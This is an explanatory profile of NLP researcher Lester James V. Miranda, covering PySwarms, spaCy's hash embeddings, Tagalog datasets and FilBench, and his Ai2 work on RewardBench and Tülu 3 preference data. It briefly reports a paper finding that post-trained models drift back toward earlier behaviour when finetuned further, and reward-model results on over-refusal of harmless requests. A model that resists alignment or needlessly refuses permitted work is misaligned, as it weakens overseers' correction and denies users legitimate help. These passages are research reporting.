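# Lester James V. Miranda: from Filipino language tools to preference data and post-training

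## Education and career, from Manila to Cambridge

Lester James V. Miranda, who goes by Lj, is a Filipino researcher in natural language processing (NLP), which involves studying and building software that handles human language. He has been a PhD student at the University of Cambridge since October 2025. He has built datasets, tools and tests for Tagalog and for Filipino, the Philippine national language, which is the standardized form of Tagalog. He has also worked on the data that developers use to turn a raw language model into a usable assistant, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle. Both kinds of work center on data, and in *Research Work* he argues that general-purpose language models depend on a careful understanding of it, from its collection to its effect on training.

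### Electronics, proteins and particle swarms

Miranda studied electronics and communications engineering at Ateneo de Manila University from 2011 to 2016, with a minor in philosophy. His thesis was about recognizing household appliances from the current they draw. He measured the current with Hall-effect sensors, which detect it by its magnetic field. In the conference paper that followed, he and three co-authors classified appliances with the k-nearest-neighbours method, which gives a new reading the most common label among the stored readings most similar to it.

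Miranda then went to Waseda University on a Japanese government scholarship for a master's degree (2016–2018) in Jinglu Hu's laboratory. There he worked on predicting what proteins do by computer, since laboratory tests are slow. He used autoencoders, neural networks that compress an input into a short code and then try to rebuild the input from that code. If the rebuilding succeeds, the code has kept the important information, and a second program can use it to predict the protein's function. Miranda and Hu published two papers on this in 2018. One used denoising autoencoders, which learn to restore the clean version of a deliberately damaged input.

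His best-documented project from those years is PySwarms, a free Python library for particle swarm optimization, which searches for the lowest or highest value of a function. In *PySwarms*, Miranda (2017) wrote that he started it because researchers had published many variants of the method but had no common framework for comparing them, and the existing Python packages were either too narrow or aimed at evolutionary algorithms in general.

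The method moves many trial solutions, called particles, through the space of possible answers at once. Each particle has a position and a velocity. *Particle swarm optimization* (IEEE) describes three influences on a particle's next velocity: inertia, a pull towards the best position that particle has found, and a pull towards the best position any particle in the swarm has found. Random factors vary the two pulls at each step.

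Miranda's demonstration used the sphere function, which adds up the squares of the coordinates and so has its minimum at zero. He set the weights at 0.9 for inertia, 0.5 for the particle's own best position and 0.3 for the swarm's best. Suppose a particle in one dimension has just moved from 3 to 4, so its velocity is 1. Its own best position is 3, and the swarm's best is 1. Leaving out the random factors, its new velocity is 0.9 × 1 + 0.5 × (3 − 4) + 0.3 × (1 − 4) = −0.5, so it moves back to 3.5. After many such steps the swarm gathers near zero. The method needs only the function's values, not its slope, but it is not guaranteed to find the lowest point.

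With PySwarms, a user could run this search in five lines of code. Researchers could also build their own swarms from a template by writing the rules for updating position and velocity, and the library supplied the rest. *PySwarms* (Miranda, 2018), published in the *Journal of Open Source Software*, describes the design. Miranda is the sole author and credits other contributors with helping to maintain the code. According to his CV, more than 300 other repositories and packages use the library.

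### Industry

In 2018 Miranda was a research intern at Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company. He worked on its library for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, and added a way to run training in parallel batches.

He then returned to Manila and worked for three years as a machine learning researcher at Thinking Machines Data Science, a consultancy with no connection to the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab. He built text-processing applications for a sovereign wealth fund in Singapore, led an internal team of six working on document processing, and led a team that digitized government financial statements for the World Bank.

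*Automating Financial Document Analysis for the World Bank* (2021), a Thinking Machines case study, describes a project that matches the last of these, but doesn't name the staff. The project involved 5,033 budget files from Philippine local governments, covering 2015 to 2018. The World Bank wanted to compare what each government had planned to spend with what it spent. About 35% of the files were PDF or Word documents, some of them blurry scans, and local governments used different layouts and different names for the same kind of expense.

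The team's system first searched for keywords to find the right pages. It then converted scanned pages to text, matched each line to a standard category from a list that World Bank specialists had helped to write, and checked the subtotals. The system processed a file in less than a minute, while typing one in by hand took about 30 minutes. It did not use a large language model. The team spent much of its effort on inconsistent data, which is also the subject of most of Miranda's later research.

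In 2021 he joined Explosion, the Berlin company that makes spaCy, an open-source library for processing text, and Prodigy, a tool for annotating data (labeling it, by hand or with a model, to train or test a system). He worked as a machine learning engineer on the spaCy team until 2023.

### From industry to research

In *Reflections of a Pinoy applying to CS PhD programs abroad*, an October 2025 essay, Miranda writes that he decided to do a PhD in 2021, the year he joined Explosion, but took four years to apply. One reason was competition from applicants with first-author papers at leading conferences, which new doctoral students in the field often had. He had industry experience but not that kind of publication record. His CV supports this account, listing no selected publications between October 2018 and December 2022.

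He ended the gap with Explosion's first technical report, written with five colleagues, on how spaCy represents words as numbers. In the essay he says the report gave him the confidence to work on Tagalog independently, which led to a dataset of labelled names and to calamanCy, a Tagalog toolkit. He traces his interest in data to his engineering work on Prodigy.

He was then a predoctoral researcher at Ai2 from 2023 to 2025. He worked on post-training, which turns a model that predicts text into one that follows instructions and suits its users. An example helps explain the main terms. Suppose someone asks a model to explain to a ten-year-old why the sea is salty. One response reads: "Rain washes tiny bits of salt out of rocks, and rivers carry them to the sea. The water evaporates, but the salt stays." The other is a correct paragraph about sodium and chloride ions that is too technical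 for a ten-year-old.

In supervised finetuning (SFT), developers train a model on a prompt and a good response, so that it becomes more likely to produce similar text. Preference data also includes a worse response, and an annotator, human or machine, marks the better one as chosen and the other as rejected. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert, who was one of Miranda's colleagues at Ai2, explains that developers collect these pairs because nobody can write down an exact formula for what people want from a model. People's choices between responses serve as a substitute.

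Developers can use the pair in two ways. One is to train a reward model, a separate model that scores responses in place of a human judge. It learns from many thousands of such pairs, and in this case it learns to score the child-friendly answer above the other one. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The other way, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs no reward model. It trains the language model itself to make the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, measuring the change against a frozen copy of the model from before the training. With both methods, annotators' mistakes carry over to the language model. If annotators tend to pick the longer answer, for example, the model learns to be long-winded.

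At Ai2, Miranda worked with teams on preference annotation; RewardBench, a test of reward models; and Tülu 3, an openly published recipe for post-training. He writes on his news page that his main work on Tülu 3 and the OLMo 2 models was enlarging the preference data for DPO. He also prepared SFT examples that teach OLMo 3, which Ai2 released after he had left, to use software tools, a contribution he calls small. The first project he co-led at the institute appeared in October 2024.

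He credits Ai2 with showing him what high-quality research looks like. The essay also gives the rule he drew from these years, "people over projects, projects over publications". He looks first for people he wants to work with, because he thinks any topic is interesting in the right company. He wrote this looking back, after his applications had succeeded, but his publication record is consistent with it, since most of his papers after 2023 have many authors, often from several institutions.

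Miranda attended his first NLP conference only in the summer of 2025, at the Association for Computational Linguistics meeting in Vienna. He had four papers there, three as first or joint first author. He plays down the number in *Field Report* (Miranda, 2025), noting that the projects had finished at different times and that his part in one went back to 2023.

By then he had a place at Cambridge. He had applied to seven doctoral programmes, with Hu among his recommenders, and also had offers from the United States and Canada. In October 2025 he started at the university's Language Technology Laboratory under Anna Korhonen. Some copies of his homepage still describe him as a predoctoral researcher at Ai2, but his "about" page gives the Cambridge position. In a Cambridge profile he describes his subject as equitable language technology through "cheap, fast, and specialized language models".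 In April 2026, with Ivan Vulić and Korhonen, he published *Polyglot Teachers*, on choosing models to write training data in many languages.

### The ljvmiranda921 blog

Miranda named his blog after his account on the code-sharing site GitHub. He started it to tell the story of his life in technology, and on the "about" page he says he believes in technology that is "open, enabling, and life-giving". The blog's licence lets anyone share and adapt the text if they credit him.

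His posts include the 2017 announcement of PySwarms, conference reports, notes on annotation, and a weekend experiment in getting language models to draw a swordsman in pixel art. The largest group is probably his *Filipino NLP Collection*, which runs from a 2022 post on parsing Tagalog sentences to the 2025 release of FilBench, a test of language models in Filipino. One post, a reflection on language and meaning, has a Filipino title.

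Several posts are small experiments. In *Guest lecture @ UNC Charlotte*, Miranda (2024) used disinformation as an example to test how well a language model could label data for a fact-checking system. He had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, judge whether statements supported or opposed a topic. Its labels were competitive with those of a model he had trained on the original human annotations, and he worked faster and more accurately when correcting its labels than when starting from scratch. To his surprise, GPT-3.5 did worse when he gave it the guidelines written for human annotators. He suspected that instructions for people don't work well as prompts, but acknowledged that the way he fed in the document could be to blame. He recommended having human annotators check a model's output before using it. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so its scores are a poor guide to how current models would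 perform.

He has written about AI safety, alignment and governance only in passing, and the posts contain nothing on catastrophic risk. In his CV, he uses the word "alignment" alongside post-training, for work such as preference annotation. In the Vienna report he named *Language Models Resist Alignment* as one of the conference's best papers. He summarized its finding as a kind of elasticity, in which a post-trained model tends to return towards its earlier behaviour when it is finetuned further, and more so if it is larger or has seen more pretraining data. He made no argument of his own about what this means for safety.

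In *Desiderata for Filipino NLP in the Age of LLMs* (2024), Miranda points out that something harmless in one culture may be harmful in another, and he wants Filipino researchers to have a say in how developers train the next multilingual models. He objects to what he calls the "sweatshop model", in which companies hire Filipino annotators but give them no part in writing the guidelines they follow. He would rather Filipinos join grassroots projects that collect and check the data themselves.

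In a May 2026 post, *The Filipino qualities we need to build world-class language technologies*, Miranda argues that the Philippines can build its own language models, and that the effort needs computing grants and, more importantly, a central decision-maker to coordinate scattered teams. He had trouble identifying the country's current AI strategy. International trackers pointed to a trade department roadmap, but according to the department's website, a newer one from the science department had replaced it, and he could find only a set of slides for the newer one. He says he is not yet well versed in "sovereign" models, where a country owns the whole development process. He first wants to know what such a model would be for, and doubts it is worth building if the next release of ChatGPT or Claude would meet the same need.

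## spaCy and language resources for Filipino

At Explosion, Miranda worked on spaCy, Prodigy and spacy-llm. spaCy runs text through a series of components called a pipeline. One component splits the text into words, another marks the nouns and verbs, and another finds the names. Annotators use Prodigy to label the examples that such components learn from. The spacy-llm add-on lets developers use a large language model for a step of the pipeline.

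### How spaCy represents words

A neural network works on numbers, so the software first has to turn each word into a vector, a list of numbers. The usual method keeps a table with one row per word, and training adjusts the rows until words with similar uses have similar numbers. This table grows with the vocabulary and has no row for a word that didn't occur in training. spaCy uses a smaller table and a technique called hashing, which *Multi hash embeddings in spaCy* (Miranda, Kádár et al., 2022) explains and tests. Miranda and Ákos Kádár contributed equally as the paper's lead authors.

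A hash function is a fixed rule that turns any string of letters into a number. The number looks random, but the same string always gives the same one. For each word, spaCy takes three steps:

1. It applies four different hash functions to the word, which gives four large numbers.
2. It divides each number by the number of rows in the table and keeps the remainder, which picks out a row.
3. It adds the four rows together, and the sum is the word's vector.

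Using several hashes makes it unlikely that two words end up with the same vector. Suppose the table has 1,000 rows. With one hash, two words have a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the same row, in which case the model can't tell them apart by this vector. With two hashes, they match only if they pick the same two rows, in either order because the rows are summed, and the chance falls to about 2 in a million. spaCy's main table has 5,000 rows. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a single hash would leave almost every word sharing its row with another, while with four hashes two words very rarely share all their rows.

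spaCy repeats the procedure for four features of each word, each with its own table. For "Manila" these are the lowercased form ("manila"), the first character ("M"), the last three characters ("ila") and the shape ("Xxxxx", a capital followed by small letters, with long runs cut to four). A small network then merges the four vectors into one. A word that is new to the model can therefore still resemble familiar words in its ending or its capital letter.

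To test the design, the team trained spaCy's model for finding named entities (names of particular people, organizations, places and so on) on six datasets, changing only how the model represented words. They measured the results by F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the true names it finds. On a scale of 0 to 100, hashing and an ordinary table both scored 77 on Spanish news and 81 on OntoNotes, a large English collection. On Dutch news, the ordinary table scored 75 and hashing scored 73.

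Hashing scored 54 to the ordinary table's 44 on a set of anatomy texts, probably because the experiment excluded words that occurred fewer than ten times from the ordinary table. When the team included all words, the ordinary table's score on the anatomy development data rose from 67 to 78, level with hashing. The ordinary table also did better on names that were absent from the training data, by 65 to 60 on Spanish news, but this gap disappeared once both models had vectors pretrained on other text.

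Hashing saved memory in some setups but not others. With a tenth as many rows as the ordinary table, it scored about one point lower on Spanish news and three points lower on Dutch archaeology reports. At spaCy's default settings, however, the hash tables had more rows than the ordinary ones on most datasets, because the ordinary tables had dropped the rare words.

To the team's surprise, one hash did about as well as four on most datasets. Extra hashes clearly helped only on OntoNotes, which has by far the largest vocabulary, raising the score from 77 to 82. Miranda and colleagues suggested that the other features make up for collisions, since two words that share a row in the main table usually differ in their ending or shape. Using the raw word without these features increased the error on Dutch news by half.

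### Names in Tagalog news

Miranda took up Tagalog because he was the only Filipino on the spaCy team and thought nobody else would add the language. In his collection of Filipino work, he compares taking it up to picking up a cereal box from the floor of an empty grocery aisle. He began publishing work on Filipino in 2022, after leaving his consulting job in Manila.

spaCy's components learn from labeled text, and Tagalog had very little of it. The main public dataset of Tagalog names, WikiANN, came from an automatic method that its makers had applied to 282 languages. When Miranda relabeled its test portion by hand, the original organization labels scored an F1 of only 0.59 out of 100 against his corrections.

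Miranda therefore built a new dataset, TLUnified-NER, which he describes in *Developing a Named Entity Recognition Dataset for Tagalog* (2023). The texts are news reports that Metro Manila outlets published between 2009 and early 2020. He took them from TLUnified, a larger corpus that Jan Christian Blaise Cruz and Charibeth Cheng compiled. The dataset has about 7,800 documents and three labels: person, organization and location. To reduce confusion, Miranda left out the "miscellaneous" label that similar English datasets use.

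Three native speakers, including Miranda, all labeled the same texts in Prodigy, in six rounds of two to three weeks. After each round they discussed the confusing cases and revised the guidelines. Miranda also wrote about annotation on his blog that year, in *Some thoughts on the annotation process*.

Agreement between the annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. On words that at least one annotator had marked, it was 0.65. The second measure is stricter because it excludes the words that neither annotator marked, and most words in a news report are plainly not names and are easy to agree on.

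Miranda then trained several models on the data. The best used word vectors from RoBERTa Tagalog, a language model trained on Tagalog text, and reached an F1 of 90.34. It could use context, which matters for a word like *Ombudsman* that can mean either an official or an office. He also gave the task to general language models without training examples. GPT-4 scored 65.89 and the first version of Claude 58.88, while the small open models all scored below 16.

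In August 2023, Miranda published a post called *Do large language models work on Tagalog?* In its figures, they performed much worse than a small model trained for the task. The comparison gave the trained model an advantage, because it had learned from 6,252 documents labeled under the same guidelines. The large language models had only a prompt, and Miranda cautioned that results can vary greatly with its wording.

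### calamanCy

The dataset became one part of calamanCy, a free toolkit that Miranda named after *kalamansi*, a Philippine citrus fruit. The toolkit is a set of ready-made spaCy pipelines for Tagalog (Miranda, 2023, *calamanCy*). A user loads one in a few lines of code and passes it a sentence such as *Ako si Juan de la Cruz* ("I am Juan de la Cruz"). The pipeline labels each word's part of speech and grammatical features, identifies which words depend on which, and marks the names.

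There are three versions. The medium one takes up 77 megabytes and the large one 455. The third uses a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and is more accurate but needs more computing power. The three scored 87.67, 88.90 and 90.34 at identifying names, so the medium version was less than three points behind the transformer. All three labeled parts of speech with about 97% accuracy.

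The pipelines were weakest at analyzing sentence structure. The transformer version linked 80.9% of words to the right word with the right grammatical relation, compared with 70.3% for the large version and 54.4% for the medium version. A pipeline that spaCy's developers built for Catalan reached 79.3% on the same Tagalog sentences. Miranda was surprised by how well such alternatives did and attributed this to the shortage of Tagalog training data. The only two treebanks he had, which are collections of sentences with their grammatical structure marked as trees, held 149 sentences in total. He planned to help build a larger one.

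### A Tagalog treebank

The larger treebank, UD-NewsCrawl, appeared in 2025 with 15,619 sentences and about 361,000 words and punctuation marks. Miranda worked on it with two specialists in the language. According to its paper, Elsie Or, a linguist at the University of the Philippines Diliman, led the annotation, and Angelina Aquino advised on the labeling scheme. Miranda helped with quality control and trained the first models on the data.

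Fifteen native speakers, most of them with university training in linguistics, labeled the sentences in the UD-NewsCrawl Treebank (Aquino, Miranda and Or, 2025). They earned 2,500 pesos (about €40) per 100 sentences, which took an estimated 20 hours. Planning and annotation took 16 months, and quality control took another year. To check quality, the team trained a spaCy model on the finished labels and rechecked sentences where its output differed from the annotators' labels. They corrected between 15% and 22% of these, depending on the type of label.

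The treebank follows Universal Dependencies, a scheme for describing the grammar of every language with one set of labels. Tagalog's way of marking the subject does not fit the scheme well. The three sentences below all mean "The man gave flowers to the woman." The word *ang* marks the subject, and the form of the verb shows the subject's role in the action.

| Tagalog sentence | Subject |
|---|---|
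| *Nagbigay **ang lalaki** ng bulaklak sa babae* | the man, who gives |
| *Binigay ng lalaki **ang bulaklak** sa babae* | the flowers, which he gives |
| *Binigyan ng lalaki ng bulaklak **ang babae*** | the woman, who receives |

In English, making the flowers the subject requires a passive, in which the man moves into an optional phrase ("by the man"). In Tagalog, the man remains a core part of the sentence, and the treebank's makers regard all three versions as equally basic. But the subject relation in Universal Dependencies is modeled on languages like English, where the subject is normally the one who acts, and thevocabulary for the second verb form is "Pass", for passive. Aquino and colleagues used the available labels but argued that the mismatch shows how far English has become the default model for describing other languages.

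The best parser trained on the treebank got 81.0% of words fully right. It scored 68.5% on one of the two older treebanks, where the best earlier result was 50.4%, though that test had only 128 sentences. The treebank's texts are narrow in range. They come from news sites and date from 2011 or earlier, and more than 60% deal with entertainment or health. The treebank's makers acknowledged that language models can now do many of the tasks that people once built parsers for. They argued that treebanks are still worth making because explicit labels let linguists test ideas about grammar and examine what a model has learned.

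### Why he turned to language models

Miranda had argued that hand-built components were worthwhile because language models often did poorly in Filipino and because components are easier for developers to inspect. By the end of 2024, that year's progress in multilingual models had impressed him. In *Desiderata for Filipino NLP in the Age of LLMs*, he still defended building components, but he also wanted Filipino researchers to produce data and tests for the developers of multilingual models, instead of waiting for the models to improve.

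Miranda gave priority to supervised finetuning (SFT) data. Pretraining a model is expensive, but a laboratory with a decent grant can finetune one with 7 billion parameters. Researchers could also stay in their own fields by recasting existing datasets as questions and answers. Tülu 3, for example, used a set of questions about scientific papers to train a general model. Preference data mattered too, but he thought it required more annotation and models that already worked well in Filipino.

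He proposed a target of 100,000 to 400,000 examples, ideally spread evenly over the major Philippine languages. The best existing source, the Aya dataset, had about 1,460 for Tagalog. It had 4.12 million for Cebuano, the country's second most widely spoken language, but most of these were translations or came from the Cebuano Wikipedia, most of which a bot had written in unnatural language.

His second priority was a proper benchmark. He complained that people were judging models by single screenshots of ChatGPT writing Filipino, when a short exchange can hide a model's trouble with idioms or culture. He knew that developers might start to optimize for a benchmark's score, but he thought "we just need something instead of nothing".

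### FilBench

Eight months later he and four colleagues released that benchmark. Miranda, Aco and colleagues (2025), in *FilBench*, gathered existing datasets in Filipino, Tagalog and Cebuano and chose the tasks after surveying what researchers on Philippine languages had studied between 2006 and 2023. There are four groups:

- Cultural knowledge covers facts, local exam questions, Filipino values and words with several meanings.
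- Classical NLP covers finding names, sorting texts by topic and judging whether a review is positive. TLUnified-NER is part of this group.
- Reading comprehension covers questions about a passage, its difficulty, and whether one statement follows from another.
- Generation consists of translation, mostly from English into Filipino.

The first three groups use multiple-choice questions, and the score is the percentage of correct answers. For translation, the team used ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording a model's translation shares, in the same order, with a human translation. As a check, three of the authors answered 150 items. Their answers agreed closely with the official ones, and their translations scored 78 against the official translations.

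The team tested 27 models. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, scored highest, at 72.23%. The table lists its scores and those of some other models, including two SEA-LION models, which AI Singapore made by further training existing models for Southeast Asian languages.

| Model | Overall | Culture | Classical NLP | Reading | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.23 | 73.29 | 89.03 | 80.12 | 46.48 |
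| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.67 | 76.75 | 87.28 | 72.99 | 33.67 |
| SEA-LION v3 70B | 61.07 | 76.78 | 89.99 | 53.56 | 23.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, its base | 59.66 | 72.16 | 90.27 | 52.17 | 24.03 |
| SEA-LION v3 9B | 56.14 | 64.44 | 88.55 | 54.46 | 17.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B, its base | 53.33 | 63.69 | 87.47 | 50.65 | 11.51 |

The overall score depends heavily on how much weight each group gets. The paper's formula weights each group by its number of examples, but the published totals match a plain average of the four. Under the formula, translation would count for only about 3% of the total, and GPT-4o would score about 82.

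Translation was the weakest area for nearly every model, with an average of 17%. In a sample of 100 failures by GPT-4o, 47 ran on too long, 34 did not follow the instruction and 19 added invented content. This suggests that part of the problem was the format of the answers rather than knowledge of Filipino. When the team added one worked example to the prompt, the smaller GPT-4o mini's score on translating news documents rose from 28 to 55.

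These results partly support Miranda's earlier case for training on local data. All three SEA-LION models in the test scored 1.4 to 2.9 points higher than the models they came from, but the best of them was still 11 points behind GPT-4o. It scored slightly higher than GPT-4o on culture and classical NLP and far lower on reading and translation. Starting from a stronger general model would have helped much more than regional training did.

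That fits his view that Filipinos should try to get their languages into the leading multilingual models, and it gives reason to doubt that a regional model would beat them. But it tests his proposal only indirectly, because SEA-LION covers 13 languages and the team did not know how much Filipino text each model had been trained on. He later tested the idea more directly by training models on Tagalog data and scoring them on FilBench.

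GPT-4o still led the benchmark's public leaderboard on November 28, 2025. A higher translation score, 54.65, had raised its total to 74.27. The ranking is a poor guide to the models of late 2026, but other tests of Filipino have covered newer ones. *KatotohananQA* (Nery, Catignas and Tiam-Lee, 2025) translated a well-known English test of truthfulness and used it on seven commercial models. Most were clearly less truthful in Filipino than in English, but GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini held up well. *PACUTE* (2026) tests models from the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 3 series on the structure of Filipino words.

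### Collaborators and shared projects

FilBench began with Miranda, Elyanah Aco and Conner Manuel, who worked together on a volunteer annotation project run by the AI company Hugging Face. Cruz, whose corpus Miranda had used for TLUnified-NER, joined later, as did Joseph Marvin Imperial, who has worked on names and reading difficulty in Cebuano. In *Introducing FilBench*, Miranda (2025) recalls that all five were volunteers in different time zones and had to scrounge for computing power.

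FilBench is now also the name of a wider collective of students, engineers and enthusiasts. Miranda organizes the group and leads some of its projects. According to FilBench's *come sit with us* (2025), the group is neither a company nor a research institute, and more than ten people were willing to collaborate by November 2025. That month, FilBench announced new work on tests and training data.

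Miranda contributed to three larger projects. He was one of four people credited as major contributors to SEACrowd, a catalogue of datasets and a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, alongside more than 50 other authors. He was one of 13 authors of Universal NER, which provides hand-labeled names in many languages under a common scheme. He was also part of the very large group of authors behind SEA-VL, a collection of images and captions from Southeast Asia.

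Miranda wants the next version of FilBench to cover all the major regional languages of the Philippines. In the same post, he worried that the next general model might make a Filipino model unnecessary, a concern he repeated in May 2026.

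## Preference data and reward models at the Allen Institute for AI

At Ai2, Miranda worked on tests of reward models and on the preference pairs that developers use for training. Both kinds of work depend on how a reward model turns pairs into scores.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

A reward model is usually a copy of a language model with a new final layer, which outputs a single number, the score, instead of predicting the next word. In training, it scores both responses in a preference pair, and the training adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

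loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The two r's are the scores, and log is the natural logarithm. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), turns the difference between the scores into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that an annotator would prefer the chosen response.

If the chosen response scores 2.5 and the rejected one 1.5, the gap is 1, so the probability is 0.73 and the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the two scores were equal, the loss would be 0.69, and if the rejected response were ahead by 1, it would be 1.31. Pairs that the model ranks incorrectly therefore change it the most.

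The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Scores of 102.5 and 101.5 would give the same loss as 2.5 and 1.5, so a single score means little unless compared with the score of another response to the same prompt.

### RewardBench

Before 2024, developers mostly evaluated reward models on the test portions of older preference datasets. Annotators disagreed so often in those datasets that accuracy peaked at 60% to 70%. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced RewardBench as an alternative in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. Miranda was the fourth of the paper's twelve authors.

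The benchmark has 2,985 triples, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The team looked for pairs of responses in which one is better for a reason people can check, such as a bug in the other.

| Section | Triples | What the reward model has to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A thorough answer and a weaker one |
| Chat Hard | 456 | A correct answer and a plausible one that misses the point |
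| Safety | 740 | A refusal and a harmful answer, or a helpful answer and a needless refusal |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code or mathematics and a version with mistakes |

The reward model scores each response separately and gets the triple right if it scores the chosen response higher. Accuracy is the percentage of triples it gets right, and guessing would give 50%. The paper's overall score also includes some of the older test sets, at half weight.

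The test also works on a model trained with DPO. The model's score for a response is based on how much more likely it is to produce that response than the frozen copy is.

The team tested more than 80 models. Most of the leading ones scored above 90% on Chat, but Chat Hard was much more difficult. The best open model, ArmoRM, scored 76.8% on Chat Hard, and no other model in the top twenty passed 69%. Starling-RM-34B, fifth overall, scored only 31.3% on a group of pairs where the rejected response answers a similar but different prompt, below the 50% expected from guessing.

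Safety results varied between models. UltraRM-13b scored refusal above compliance for only 18% of dangerous requests, so a language model trained on its scores would tend to learn to comply. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored refusal higher for 93% of dangerous requests, but also for 58% of the harmless requests that contained alarming words.

Lambert and colleagues acknowledged that they had not yet shown that a high RewardBench score leads to a better language model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which Miranda did not co-author, examined this with a harder test. Most of its prompts are new and come from real users, and in five of its six sections the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. Models score about 20 points lower on average than on the first version, though part of the drop comes from the format, since guessing now gives 25%.

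The team tested whether the benchmark scores predict anything useful by having 113 reward models choose the best of 16 responses to each prompt in a set of other tests. The quality of their choices closely followed their benchmark scores, with a correlation of 0.87. The scores were less reliable at predicting training results. When the team used 17 reward models to train the same language model, all the reasonably good ones gave similar results, except those whose base model or training prompts differed from the language model's. Those gave much worse results, even when they ranked near the top of the benchmark.

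Miranda's own follow-up was M-RewardBench, a multilingual version that he co-led.

### The Tülu 3 preference pipeline

For *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), Miranda worked on the preference pairs themselves. The team set out to publish everything needed to repeat the post-training of a strong model. When they wrote the paper, no model in the top 50 of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, had released its post-training data.

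The team started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and trained them in three stages: SFT, DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The DPO stage needed hundreds of thousands of preference pairs. The team made most of them by adapting the method behind UltraFeedback, an earlier dataset with ratings by a language model:

1. The team selects prompts. Some come from the SFT data, some from the same sources but unused in SFT, and some from elsewhere. The team also adds conditions to existing prompts, such as a required number of paragraphs.
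2. Four models, drawn at random from a pool, each write a response. The pool had 22 models, from small and dated ones such as Falcon 7B to GPT-4o. For some prompts, Tülu's own SFT model writes one of the responses, which makes the data on-policy, meaning that it includes text by the model in training.
3. GPT-4o rates every response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness.
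4. The response with the highest average becomes the chosen one. A random draw from the responses with lower averages supplies the rejected one.

Suppose the prompt is "Explain in exactly two sentences why leaves change color", and the ratings (invented here) are as follows.

| Response | Helpfulness | Instruction-following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, two sentences | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.75 |
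| B: correct, five sentences | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.00 |
| C: two sentences, one false | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3.25 |
| D: vague and partly wrong | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.50 |

Response A is the chosen response, and the rejected one is drawn at random from B, C and D, with equal odds. Pairing A with B mainly trains the model to respect the two-sentence limit, while pairing it with C trains accuracy. The random draw thus produces a mix of close and easy comparisons.

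When ratings are averaged, high scores in some areas can hide a low score in another. A response rated 2 for truthfulness and 5 on the other three aspects would average 4.25 and rank above a response rated 4 on all four.

About 20,000 pairs came from a different method that needs no ratings. GPT-4o rewrote an instruction to drop one of its conditions, and the answer to this easier version became the rejected response to the original. For example, if the original asked for two sentences and a mention of chlorophyll, the rejected response might not mention chlorophyll.

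### Length-normalized DPO

The team trained on these pairs with a variant of DPO that takes the length of each response into account:

loss = −log σ(β × G_chosen / L_chosen − β × G_rejected / L_rejected)

G measures how much more likely a response is under the model being trained than under the frozen copy. For a prompt x and a response y, it is log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), where π is the model being trained and π_ref is the frozen copy. L is the length of the response in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. The formula has the same form as the reward-model loss, with β × G / L in place of the score. Standard DPO does not divide by L.

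Without that division, long responses have an advantage because G adds up the changes over all the tokens. If training raises the log-probability of each token by 0.01, G is 4 for a 400-token response but only 0.5 for a 50-token one. The model can then reduce its loss by only slightly raising the probability of each token in long chosen responses. Dividing by length gives 0.01 in both cases.

This helps counter the bias towards long answers that is common in preference data, but it does not change the labels. If GPT-4o rated a padded answer highest, that answer would still be the chosen one.

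In an early comparison on UltraFeedback, length-normalized DPO was the only method that improved on the SFT model, raising its average across the team's tests from 55.7 to 57.3. Standard DPO scored 55.2. The comparison was uneven because the team reported six settings for the length-normalized version, with results from 46.8 to 57.3, but only one for standard DPO.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a language model with a separate reward model, reached 55.5. In a later comparison, PPO performed nearly as well as DPO but took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one. Lambert and colleagues thought more tuning might improve PPO, but chose DPO for the preference stage because experiments with it took less compute.

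### Which data helped

The team also found that adding more unique prompts improved results on several tests. Adding more pairs from the same prompts didn't help. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, and the team paired them in different ways to expand the data from 64,000 pairs to 383,000. The average score stayed about the same, and scores on some tests fell slightly.

Including on-policy data worked better than using only other models' responses. Prompts the model had not seen in SFT worked slightly better than reused ones, though the best mix contained both. Preference pairs written specifically for mathematics and coding did not improve either skill, so the team left them out.

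The choice of language model to judge responses made little difference. The team had five models rate the same responses to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then trained a model on each set of ratings. The trained models' average scores ranged from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge to 57.3 with GPT-4o. For comparison, changing only the random seed in SFT moved the 8-billion-parameter model's average by 0.3. Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download, came within 0.1 of GPT-4o. The team chose GPT-4o because it was easy to use, cheap and fast.

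The final mixes had 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter (8B) model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter (70B) model. Training on them instead of UltraFeedback raised scores by 1.8 points at 8B and 3.3 at 70B. The team suspected that the larger model gained more because most of UltraFeedback's responses came from models weaker than the 70B model. The final mixes were also much larger and had newer responses, so the result does not show how much each change contributed.

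The DPO stage as a whole had a large effect:

| Test | 8B after SFT | 8B after DPO | 70B after SFT | 70B after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tests | 60.6 | 64.7 | 72.6 | 76.2 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 53.7 | 62.3 |
| Exact instructions (IFEval) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
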